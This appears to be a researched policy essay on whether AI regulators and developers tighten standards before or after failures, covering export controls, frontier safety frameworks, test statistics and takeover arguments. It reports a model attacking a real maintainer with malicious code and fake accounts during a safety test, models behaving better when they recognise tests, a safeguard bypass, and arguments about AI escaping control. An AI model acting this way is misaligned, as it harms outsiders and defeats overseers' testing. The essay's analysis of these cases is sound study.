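|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own framework | Can delay or cancel it |
| UK AI Security Institute | Agreements with developers | None |
| CAISI | Agreements with developers | None of its own |
| US Commerce Department | Export-control law | Can require a licence before any foreign person uses the model |
| European Commission | EU AI Act | Can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
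| California | 2025 law on frontier AI | None, but can seek fines |
| New York | RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | None, but can seek fines |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026. It does not approve models in advance, so its power resembles the FDA's before 1938.

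California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. A company with an undemanding framework can therefore comply easily. New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the law close to California's.

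The federal government's formal policy relies on voluntary cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the National Security Agency to decide which models have cyber abilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models". It also directs officials to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models under a different law.

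### Stricter safeguards before any known harm

Anthropic first applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company explained that it had not established that the model could significantly help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but that it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore added filters against requests for such help and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

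Test results prompted the change, and Anthropic chose caution where there was doubt. About a week earlier, however, it had made the same tier easier to meet. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer required the security measures to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model weights.

The June 2026 order also came before a visible failure. It followed reports that new models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on a large scale, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). But the government had weakened the order during drafting. A May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026). Trump cancelled the signing of that draft, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China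 (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic made a clearer change to its standard in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would require better alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and better security before training its next generation of models. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted the delay.

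The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate was two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay, although the group thought this was slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run is on hold, so the company makes up most of the lost time.

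The estimate is a good reason not to treat the delay as a substantial slowdown, but it does not measure whether the delay made the next model safer. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve alignment and protect the weights, and six weeks could help with both.

Outside tests of OpenAI's models also found a serious danger before a disaster revealed it. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The GPT-6.2 Astra runs cost a median of $168 each. The conditions favoured the models, because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

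The institute said the result supported the "Critical" rating that OpenAI had given both models for cyber risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards during a model's development, not just before release. But the rating does not show that the standard became stricter, because OpenAI's newer models were more dangerous. The tests are evidence that AI evaluation can detect a danger early, but weaker evidence that reviewers change their requirements in response.

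### The directive that withdrew two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of the researchers' report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei on 12 June.

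The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). News Times (2026) reproduced a passage: "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license". Anthropic needed the license to export the models or to give any foreign person access to them, even inside the United States. Lutnick cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality immediately, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

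The Commerce Department often sends such letters to companies that export chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. A department official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

The trigger most resembled a failed test. The directive came three days after the release, and Anthropic said it had received no report of a bypass leading to harm. The FAA grounded the MAX 9 about as quickly after the panel blowout of January 2024, but airlines knew what fault to look for, whereas the letter Anthropic received gave no specific concern. Six days later, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the department what evidence it had, whether it had held other models to the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to have the restriction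 lifted. They also asked whether officials had first given the company a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticised the order, according to Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026). Anthropic's main objection was about accuracy. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many of the older and weaker models it tested could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every one could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 left the same ability available elsewhere, including in rival products.

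Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but its claim was specific enough for the government to rebut, and the government published no contrary evidence. The company also reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extremely strong. On the public evidence, the directive looks more like a wrongful rejection than a wrongful approval caught in time. A firmer judgement isn't possible because officials may have known something they could not disclose.

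Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. This suggests that Washington influenced other releases too, although the June order had already proposed selecting trusted partners.

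The restrictions ended on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to models that materially advanced abilities relevant to national security, tell them about serious ways around its safeguards, and help them run tests. With other companies, it also began drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass, based on four questions:

- How much does it let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow?
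- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to use in a real attack?
- How easily can someone obtain it?

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same thing. A shared scale might therefore have prevented the withdrawal. It would also let companies influence how regulators rate the severity of failures in the companies' own safeguards.

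### An attack during a safety test

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project by submitting malicious code and using fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The test ran with internet access and without the model's usual cyber safeguards. The institute said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

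This was a near miss, and the reviewer's own test had put an outsider at risk. When the institute replayed the scenario to investigate, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the test, and may not carry over to behaviour outside it.

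Anthropic published its own assessment in October and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Both investigations made the event useful evidence for other reviewers. By contrast, the lessons of the 1977 near miss at the Davis-Besse reactor did not reach other plants before Three Mile Island. The investigations alone are not a stricter standard for approving models.

The July test also makes Anthropic's November delay harder to classify. Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the delay, but it was partly meant to improve alignment, and one of the company's models had misbehaved badly four months earlier. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), gave another reason for slowing down: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. The delay is still best classified as prompted by analysis, but outsiders have only the company's account of its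 motives, and the July attack could have influenced how high the company set the new standard without prompting the decision.

### More AI-assisted attacks in the autumn

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all those it had seen. On 5 December, the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide, according to Newsweek.

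These agencies were advising possible victims, not reviewing models. The closest a reviewer came to tightening its standards was Anthropic's decision, also in Amodei's November essay, to pause the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. The timing fits a response to the attacks, but Anthropic had been working on such filters since well before the autumn, so the attacks may not have prompted the pause.

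Even a strict standard at one company would have limited effect on such attacks. According to the British agency, attackers were using cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, or illicitly resold access to other models. A developer can't recall an open model once people have copied it. The attacks are also hard to trace to a particular approval, so they put less pressure on a reviewer than the crash of a certified aircraft does.

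### Where standards have loosened

The developers' frameworks have not become steadily stricter. Their main revisions include both tightening and loosening.

| Framework | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 and April 2025 | Tracked the risk of dangerous persuasion | Dropped persuasion, and allowed weaker requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
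| Google DeepMind, February and September 2025 | Had no threshold for harmful manipulation | Added one |
| Anthropic, 2023 and February 2026 | Promised to pause training if safeguards fell behind | Dropped the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did, and added regular public risk reports |

Before lowering its requirements under the new clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even so, a developer could now use another's lax standard to justify its own, a risk similar to that of rating shopping.

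Anthropic gave competition as a reason too. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time in February 2026 that it made little sense to promise to stop on its own while competitors raced ahead. Nine months later, the company still delayed a training run on its own. The delay is evidence that a reviewer can become stricter in practice after loosening its written policy. A voluntary delay is easier to abandon than a published promise, although Anthropic's published promise did not last.

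Governments have also loosened their standards. In January 2025 President Trump revoked a Biden order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. That May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden-era rule on AI exports, saying the rule would have stifled innovation. Thirteen months later the department took a stricter approach to a single company, using export controls to restrict Anthropic's models.

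In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses. The duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and AI in products such as medical devices would have until as late as August 2028. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. That is a reasonable ground for some delay, since companies can't easily comply with tests that haven't been defined. The proposal did not postpone the separate safety duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

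No visible AI failure had shown that any of these standards was too strict or unnecessary. Competition, administrative delay and political opposition to regulation explain the changes better than new evidence of safety does.

### The dispute over a federal law

The Trump administration has preferred agreements with developers to legislation. On 29 September 2026 the president and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

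In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They based their request on a forecast of what automated research could do rather than on a past disaster.

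In June, Amodei had called for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. But a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was weaker than many safety advocates wanted. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Critics said a bill already before Congress was stronger.

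The court requirement would guard against a secret or arbitrary order like the one in June. The government could not have met that requirement then, based on the evidence Anthropic has described. But the requirement would also put the burden of proof on the reviewer, and under such a rule Frances Kelsey would almost certainly have failed to keep thalidomide off the market.

Amodei's outline of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), was stricter. It proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to pace development. Government agencies or organisations they license would do the testing. Following a defined administrative process, the government could block training and internal use as well as public release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Unacceptable risk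 is a much lower threshold for government action than proof of imminent catastrophe, although the outline is a set of principles and so leaves more room for later compromise than the text of a bill.

To limit self-improvement, Amodei suggested that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Lifland calculated that the longer wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Using the same forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

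The effect is modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing could provide an extra year or two, but by these estimates his proposed wait would provide far less. The two calculations agree partly because they rely on the same model of AI progress, whose results Lifland described as highly uncertain. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström described even the 14-day commitment as inadequate almost beyond words (Häggström, 2026).

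David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Audits and risk assessments can have this effect because large companies can afford them more easily than small ones. The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, which could reflect either a shared fear or a shared commercial interest.

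A waiting period is less obviously self-serving, because the company with the best model would have the most to withhold. But if every rival had to wait too, the leader could keep its lead. A law's supporters would be weaker evidence of whom it protects than the size of the companies it covers, the independence of the testers and the exemptions for smaller developers.

States have an interest in federal AI legislation because it could replace their own laws. A bipartisan draft from June would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Anthropic's leaked bill would also have overridden some state laws, though the company said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If Congress overrides state laws without giving a federal agency a workable power to block releases, a law presented as tightening standards could leave American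 developers with fewer binding duties than before.

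## Reviewing AI when the first major failure may be unrecoverable

After the elixir poisonings, the 737 MAX crashes and the Key Bridge collapse, people could still investigate, change the standard and try again. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that trial and error cannot protect humanity from existential risks, which threaten to end it or permanently ruin its prospects, because nobody could use the lesson afterwards. An AI failure could be unrecoverable without killing everyone, but it would have to do irreparable damage and leave no chance of a later, better-reviewed attempt.

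### Could an AI failure be unrecoverable?

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues forcefully that the first major AI failure could be unrecoverable, because a sufficiently capable AI could defeat any attempt to stop it. Researchers can experiment safely only on AIs that can't do this, so their experiments always differ from the dangerous situation in the respect that matters most. An AI that would lose a fight with its developers has a reason to behave well that disappears once it would win. Yudkowsky compares this to testing whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars.

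Plans for correcting mistakes can fail too. NASA designed the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio. In 1982, an update meant to help its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky also describes the Mars Observer probe, which NASA lost after an 11-month flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The likely cause was a build-up of leaked fuel vapour in conditions that tests on Earth had not reproduced.

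Many of Yudkowsky's critics accept that there could be a first occasion on which failure would be final. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, defines it as the first time that AIs could take over if they tried. A single AI might be able to take over, and Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system. But the defenders might need powerful AIs of their own, and those AIs might be able to take over by cooperating. They might also take over without cooperating, if many sought power at around the same time. If two AIs escaped control six months apart, people would have a better chance of dealing with the first before the second escaped than if they escaped within days of each other.

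Having only one chance is not alarming in itself. As Carlsmith points out, anyone who sips from a bottle of water has only one chance to be right that it isn't poisoned, but poison is very unlikely. People landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after practising in similar enough conditions. The main disagreement is therefore about how much developers can learn from weaker AIs. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, expects to learn "a lot" from experiments and trial and error. Yudkowsky agrees that developers can learn something from weaker AIs but doubts that it will be enough.

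Experts can be badly wrong even when they understand the underlying science much better than anyone understands AI. According to *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), the designers of the bomb in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers could still correct their calculations and test again.

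Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, take an opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to behave like earlier general-purpose technologies, and would rather make society resilient than adopt drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a useful test for anyone who predicts an irreversible loss, which is to explain why every realistic route to survival or recovery would be closed. Most imaginable AI failures don't meet this test, since a blackout, a huge theft or a market crash could do great harm and still leave people able to recover.

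A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that an AI trying to take over would also be doing so for the first time, so it might fail. Another commenter doubted that people would use the extra time to prevent the next attempt.

An unrecoverable AI failure is plausible enough for reviewers to plan for, but nobody can yet estimate its probability with any precision. Reviewers therefore need to know how much harm they would risk, under different assumptions, by waiting for a failure before tightening their standards.

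### How much delay adds to the risk

Suppose that minor AI failures, which people can recover from, happen once every five years on average, and major failures, which they can't recover from, happen once every 50 years. Suppose also that reviewers do nothing until the first failure.

The chance that the first failure is a major one is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.2), or about 9%. In the other 91% of cases a minor failure comes first and the reviewers start tightening. Highway officials took 11 years after the Sunshine Skyway collapsed to publish their guide to ship collisions. At a constant rate, the chance of at least one major failure during such a delay is

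1 − e^(−rate × years) = 1 − e^(−0.02 × 11) ≈ 20%

The total chance of a major failure before the reviewers finish tightening their standards is therefore 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.20, or about 27%. If they needed only one year, the chance would be about 11%.

These figures are based on the assumption that the major failure rate stays constant. The rate could rise if AI becomes more capable during the delay. The last column of the table shows the results for a rate that starts at 0.02 when the first minor failure occurs and doubles every four years.

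| Time needed to tighten | Chance of a major failure first, constant rate | Chance of a major failure first, rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11% | 11% |
| 5 years | 18% | 22% |
| 11 years | 27% | 53% |

The rates are invented. The calculation also treats failures as independent and assumes that a stricter standard has no effect until it is complete, then works perfectly. Partial measures would lower the risk sooner, while a flawed standard would leave some of it in place. Better safeguards could also make the major failure rate fall as AI improves. But under the calculation's assumptions, even an instant response leaves the initial 9%, because in those cases there is no earlier failure to respond to.

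If reviewers tighten their standards only after a failure, preventing minor failures can make their reviewing less safe. Suppose better filters cut minor failures from 0.2 to 0.05 a year and do nothing about major ones. The chance that the first failure is major then rises from 9% to 29%. If the tightening takes 11 years to complete after the first failure, the chance of a major failure before then rises from 27% to 43%. Major failures are no more frequent, but the reviewers start tightening later. The filters are still worth having, provided that the reviewers don't treat the drop in minor failures as evidence about major ones.

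Monitoring a model after its release may not solve the problem either. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the same formula to actions that take effect instantly and can't be undone. If monitoring doesn't change how often an AI takes such actions, more monitors or faster detection won't change the probability of catastrophe. A compulsory delay before an action takes effect does help, because someone can still cancel the action. For example, a bank could hold an AI agent's large payments for a day.

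### What a clean test record can show

Reviewers who can't wait for failures have to rely on tests, but a clean test record can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it passes all *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* tests without a failure, a reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. That limit is about 3% after 100 clean tests and 0.03% after 10,000.

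Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. It gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers to also ask how thoroughly anyone looked for the harm. Under the same rule, it would take 150 years of operation without a major failure to support a claim that the rate is below 0.02 a year.

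Tests provide evidence faster than years of use, so they work well for common problems. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 harmless responses are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for that. But suppose a reviewer thinks a model is equally likely to produce harm once in 1,000 requests or once in 2,000. After 520 harmless responses, the reviewer should still give the worse rate a probability of about 44%, down from 50%. If the worse rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the other were half that, even 100,000 harmless responses would not halve the odds that the model has the worse rate.

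More skilled testing can help even when adding more requests would not. In Kaur's example, a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team attacks a model once and fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 requests to provide the same evidence if the harm rate in question were one in 1,000. The team's success rates are illustrative, and measuring them for a real team would require models already known to be safe or unsafe.

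Developers' reports do not always give readers enough information to apply the rule. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited a selection of published results that were zero or near zero. A reported 0% means little without the number of tests and the rounding rule, since one failure in 1,000 can also round to 0%. Readers also need to know what counted as a trial. In Google's Gemini report, for example, a model passed a challenge if it succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge's complexity.

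A more serious problem is that a model may recognise a test, which would undermine the assumption of independent trials behind all the calculations above. If a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, 10,000 harmless answers may all share that one cause, and they would be almost no evidence of what it does when it thinks nobody is checking. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help. This already makes it hard to judge the newer Claude models' better behaviour in the UK AI Security Institute's replayed test.

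Reviewers can make tests more realistic, examine samples of real use, or look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. Each method depends on the model not recognising it, or on tools that are still imperfect. So when dangerous behaviour is rare and the model can hide it, a failed test is now stronger evidence of danger than a passed test is of safety.

### Would a smaller disaster prompt action?

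A warning shot is a smaller disaster that alerts people to a larger one of the same kind. Some people who worry about AI hope for one, because a real event could persuade politicians who dismiss forecasts. Chernobyl is the most encouraging precedent. Within five months of the April 1986 explosion, countries had agreed on two treaties, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and the other on helping after them. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and could draft them, and the fallout had crossed borders and was easy to trace.

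AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists 12 events or types of event that campaigners used to argue for controls on a technology. The size of the harm was a poor guide to whether controls followed. Covid-19 killed millions of people and may have come from a laboratory, but the resulting efforts to ban some risky virus research did not significantly change policy. The cloning of Dolly the sheep harmed nobody, but it and mad cow disease helped to turn Europeans against genetically modified crops, even though neither had much to do with those crops, and national bans followed.

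A minor AI failure could likewise lead to strict rules about the wrong danger, or to no rules at all. If an AI agent shut down a port, investigators might first suspect a hacker or a faulty update, and the company responsible might blame the customer's settings. By the time they agreed on a cause, most people would have lost interest. Repeated small failures can also come to seem normal, as the use of pure oxygen did at NASA, which went years without a fire before the Apollo deaths.

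AI Impacts listed only events that campaigners had used, and cautions that it did not research all of them thoroughly. People can also easily credit a disaster with too much influence. The list gives the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer as a result of the discovery of the ozone hole, but countries adopted the convention in March 1985, two months before scientists published the discovery.

In the ozone case, some action came before any warning shot. Chemists predicted in 1974 that the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and the United States banned most spray-can uses in 1978. The later discovery of the ozone hole helped bring about the much broader Montreal Protocol of 1987. Leaders may have even more reason to act early on AI if they believe it threatens them personally. The June 2026 executive order and Anthropic's training delay show that some early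 action is possible, though both are modest compared with the danger their supporters describe.

### Strict rules for genetic engineering before any accident

Biologists went further in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus, which caused tumours in rodents, into bacteria that can live in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 scientists at a conference wrote an open letter warning of the wider danger.

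In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could restart under precautions matched to its estimated risk.

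The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed facilities. They also required riskier experiments to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and banned some experiments altogether.

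No accident had occurred when the NIH issued the guidelines, less than three years after the open letter and about five years after Pollack's warning. That lag was shorter than in most of the cases where reviewers waited for a failure. Scientists then tested the risks they feared under strict containment. They put a mouse virus's DNA into bacteria and found it far less infectious in that form than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments faced few special restrictions.

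This is the best precedent for strict review before any failure, but it doesn't show that the review prevented a disaster. Later evidence suggests most of the early experiments were safe. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake.

The conditions were also easier than those for AI. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, and the NIH could cut off funding to many of them. Companies had little money at stake in 1974, whereas AI developers compete for enormous revenues and pay for their own research, so a voluntary pause costs them more and a public funder can't enforce it. Bacteria also couldn't change their behavior to pass a safety test, as an AI model might.

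### Substitutes for a failure

A reviewer that can't wait for a major failure to learn from needs other events that force it to act. Several proposals would create such events, and the earlier cases give some idea of how well they would work.

Reviewers can set thresholds in advance, so that a given test result automatically triggers a stricter requirement. This removes the temptation to argue about a bad result afterwards. But the limit on a bridge's annual risk of collapse did not protect the Key Bridge, because nobody was required to calculate that risk, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when competition made pausing unattractive. A threshold is more likely to hold if someone other than the developer has to approve any change to it.

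A threshold for reviewing AI models has to measure the right thing. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and cost over $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection that the cost of that much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Officials could have changed the calculation threshold from 2027, but they could not have lowered the cost threshold, so the law would have stopped covering equally powerful models as computing got cheaper. A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid this problem, though a model might then benefit from hiding its abilities.

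Reviewers who treated a failed test like an accident would investigate it, tell other reviewers and withhold approval until someone had fixed the cause. This would have helped with the DC-10's cargo door and the 737 MAX's MCAS software, since both did badly in tests years before anyone died. But the rule needs a scale of severity, like the one Anthropic and other companies began drafting after the Fable 5 directive.

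Near-miss reports extend the same idea to models in use. In aviation, these reports can reveal faults before anyone dies. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds important limits in the Act's reporting duty and warns that incidents may go unreported. The breaker failure at Salem showed that reports also achieve little unless someone has to respond to them.

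Approvals could also expire. The risk to the Key Bridge grew for decades as ships became larger, while its original approval stayed in force. An AI model's risk can change within months, when users connect it to new tools or discover ways around its safeguards. If approvals lapsed every six months, the developer would have to show that the model was still safe, and the approval would end if the reviewer did nothing. But renewal can become a formality if reviewers check for the wrong danger, as the Key Bridge's inspectors did.

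Stricter standards should cover released models as well as new ones. S&P's 2006 mortgage model and the 1994 bridge standard did not cover existing securities or bridges. AI developers have less excuse than bridge owners for such a gap, because they can change or withdraw a model within hours if it runs on their own computers. They can't recall an open model, so its approval is close to permanent, and reviewers have good reason to demand stronger evidence before its release.

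If someone other than the developer paid reviewers, they would have one less reason to be lenient. Fees may have had a large effect on the CDO ratings, although competition and weak models also contributed. But independence from fees isn't enough, since neither the FAA nor Maryland's bridge authority depended on them. An independent AI reviewer would also need its own experts and enough access to the model to find what the developer had missed.

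Requiring developers to prove safety has perhaps the best record, judging by the contrast between Frances Kelsey's review of thalidomide and the FAA's delay in grounding the 737 MAX. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* points out that SB 1047 would have required AI developers to assess risks without making release depend on a government finding that the model was safe.

But this burden could amount to a ban. The rule of three means that no realistic number of tests can prove a very low rate of catastrophe, so a reviewer who accepted only test results could never approve a highly capable model. Kaur suggests other kinds of evidence for the rarest harms. These could include proof that a model lacks an ability it would need to cause the harm, or safeguards that work even if the model is trying to cause it. The first kind becomes unavailable as models improve. If nobody can supply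 the second, refusing approval may be right, but the reviewer should say openly that it is imposing a pause.

### The cost of acting too early

People who warn against early strictness usually cite Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, known as the Red Flag Act. It limited steam-powered road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required a crew of three, one of them walking at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Lawmakers had traction engines in mind, some weighing 12 to 14 tons, but the rules also covered the much lighter cars that followed. Parliament abolished the flag requirement and raised the speed limit to 14 miles an hour only in 1896.

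The example is weaker than its fame suggests. Fatal accidents had already happened by 1865, so the law was not purely a response to imagined harm, and railway companies and carriage operators had lobbied for the limits to protect their business. Critics have long blamed the law for Britain's loss of an early lead in cars, but *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* doesn't try to prove them right. The case is better evidence that a bad rule can last for 31 years once powerful groups benefit from it.

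The evidence that strict review has drawbacks is firmer for drugs. The FDA required expensive heart trials for diabetes drugs, and its stricter review after 1962 probably kept useful medicines from patients. Delaying AI could likewise delay medical discoveries and better defences against hackers.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that restricting a leading model gains little time, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. For a longer delay, governments would have to restrict open models and perhaps research, and their powers could keep growing. The US government once tried to limit the spread of encryption in the name of security, then backed down after court rulings and policy changes. Encryption went on to protect online shopping and banking.

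Kapoor and Narayanan would instead spend the effort on resilience, for example by finding and fixing software flaws in hospitals and power grids, and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Programs far faster than people at finding software flaws have been freely available for years, and defenders came to rely on them. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that this transition was painful and that giving defenders early access to new models could help.

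Resilience protects well against misuse because it works whichever model an attacker uses, but it is weaker against an AI that could overcome the defences themselves, which is the case where failure might be final. A few months can also be valuable if defenders use them. *Radical Optionality* proposes a middle course: governments would build the staff, knowledge and institutions to regulate advanced AI while its abilities and risks are still deeply uncertain. This would shorten the delay in the calculation above without requiring officials to decide now how strict to be.

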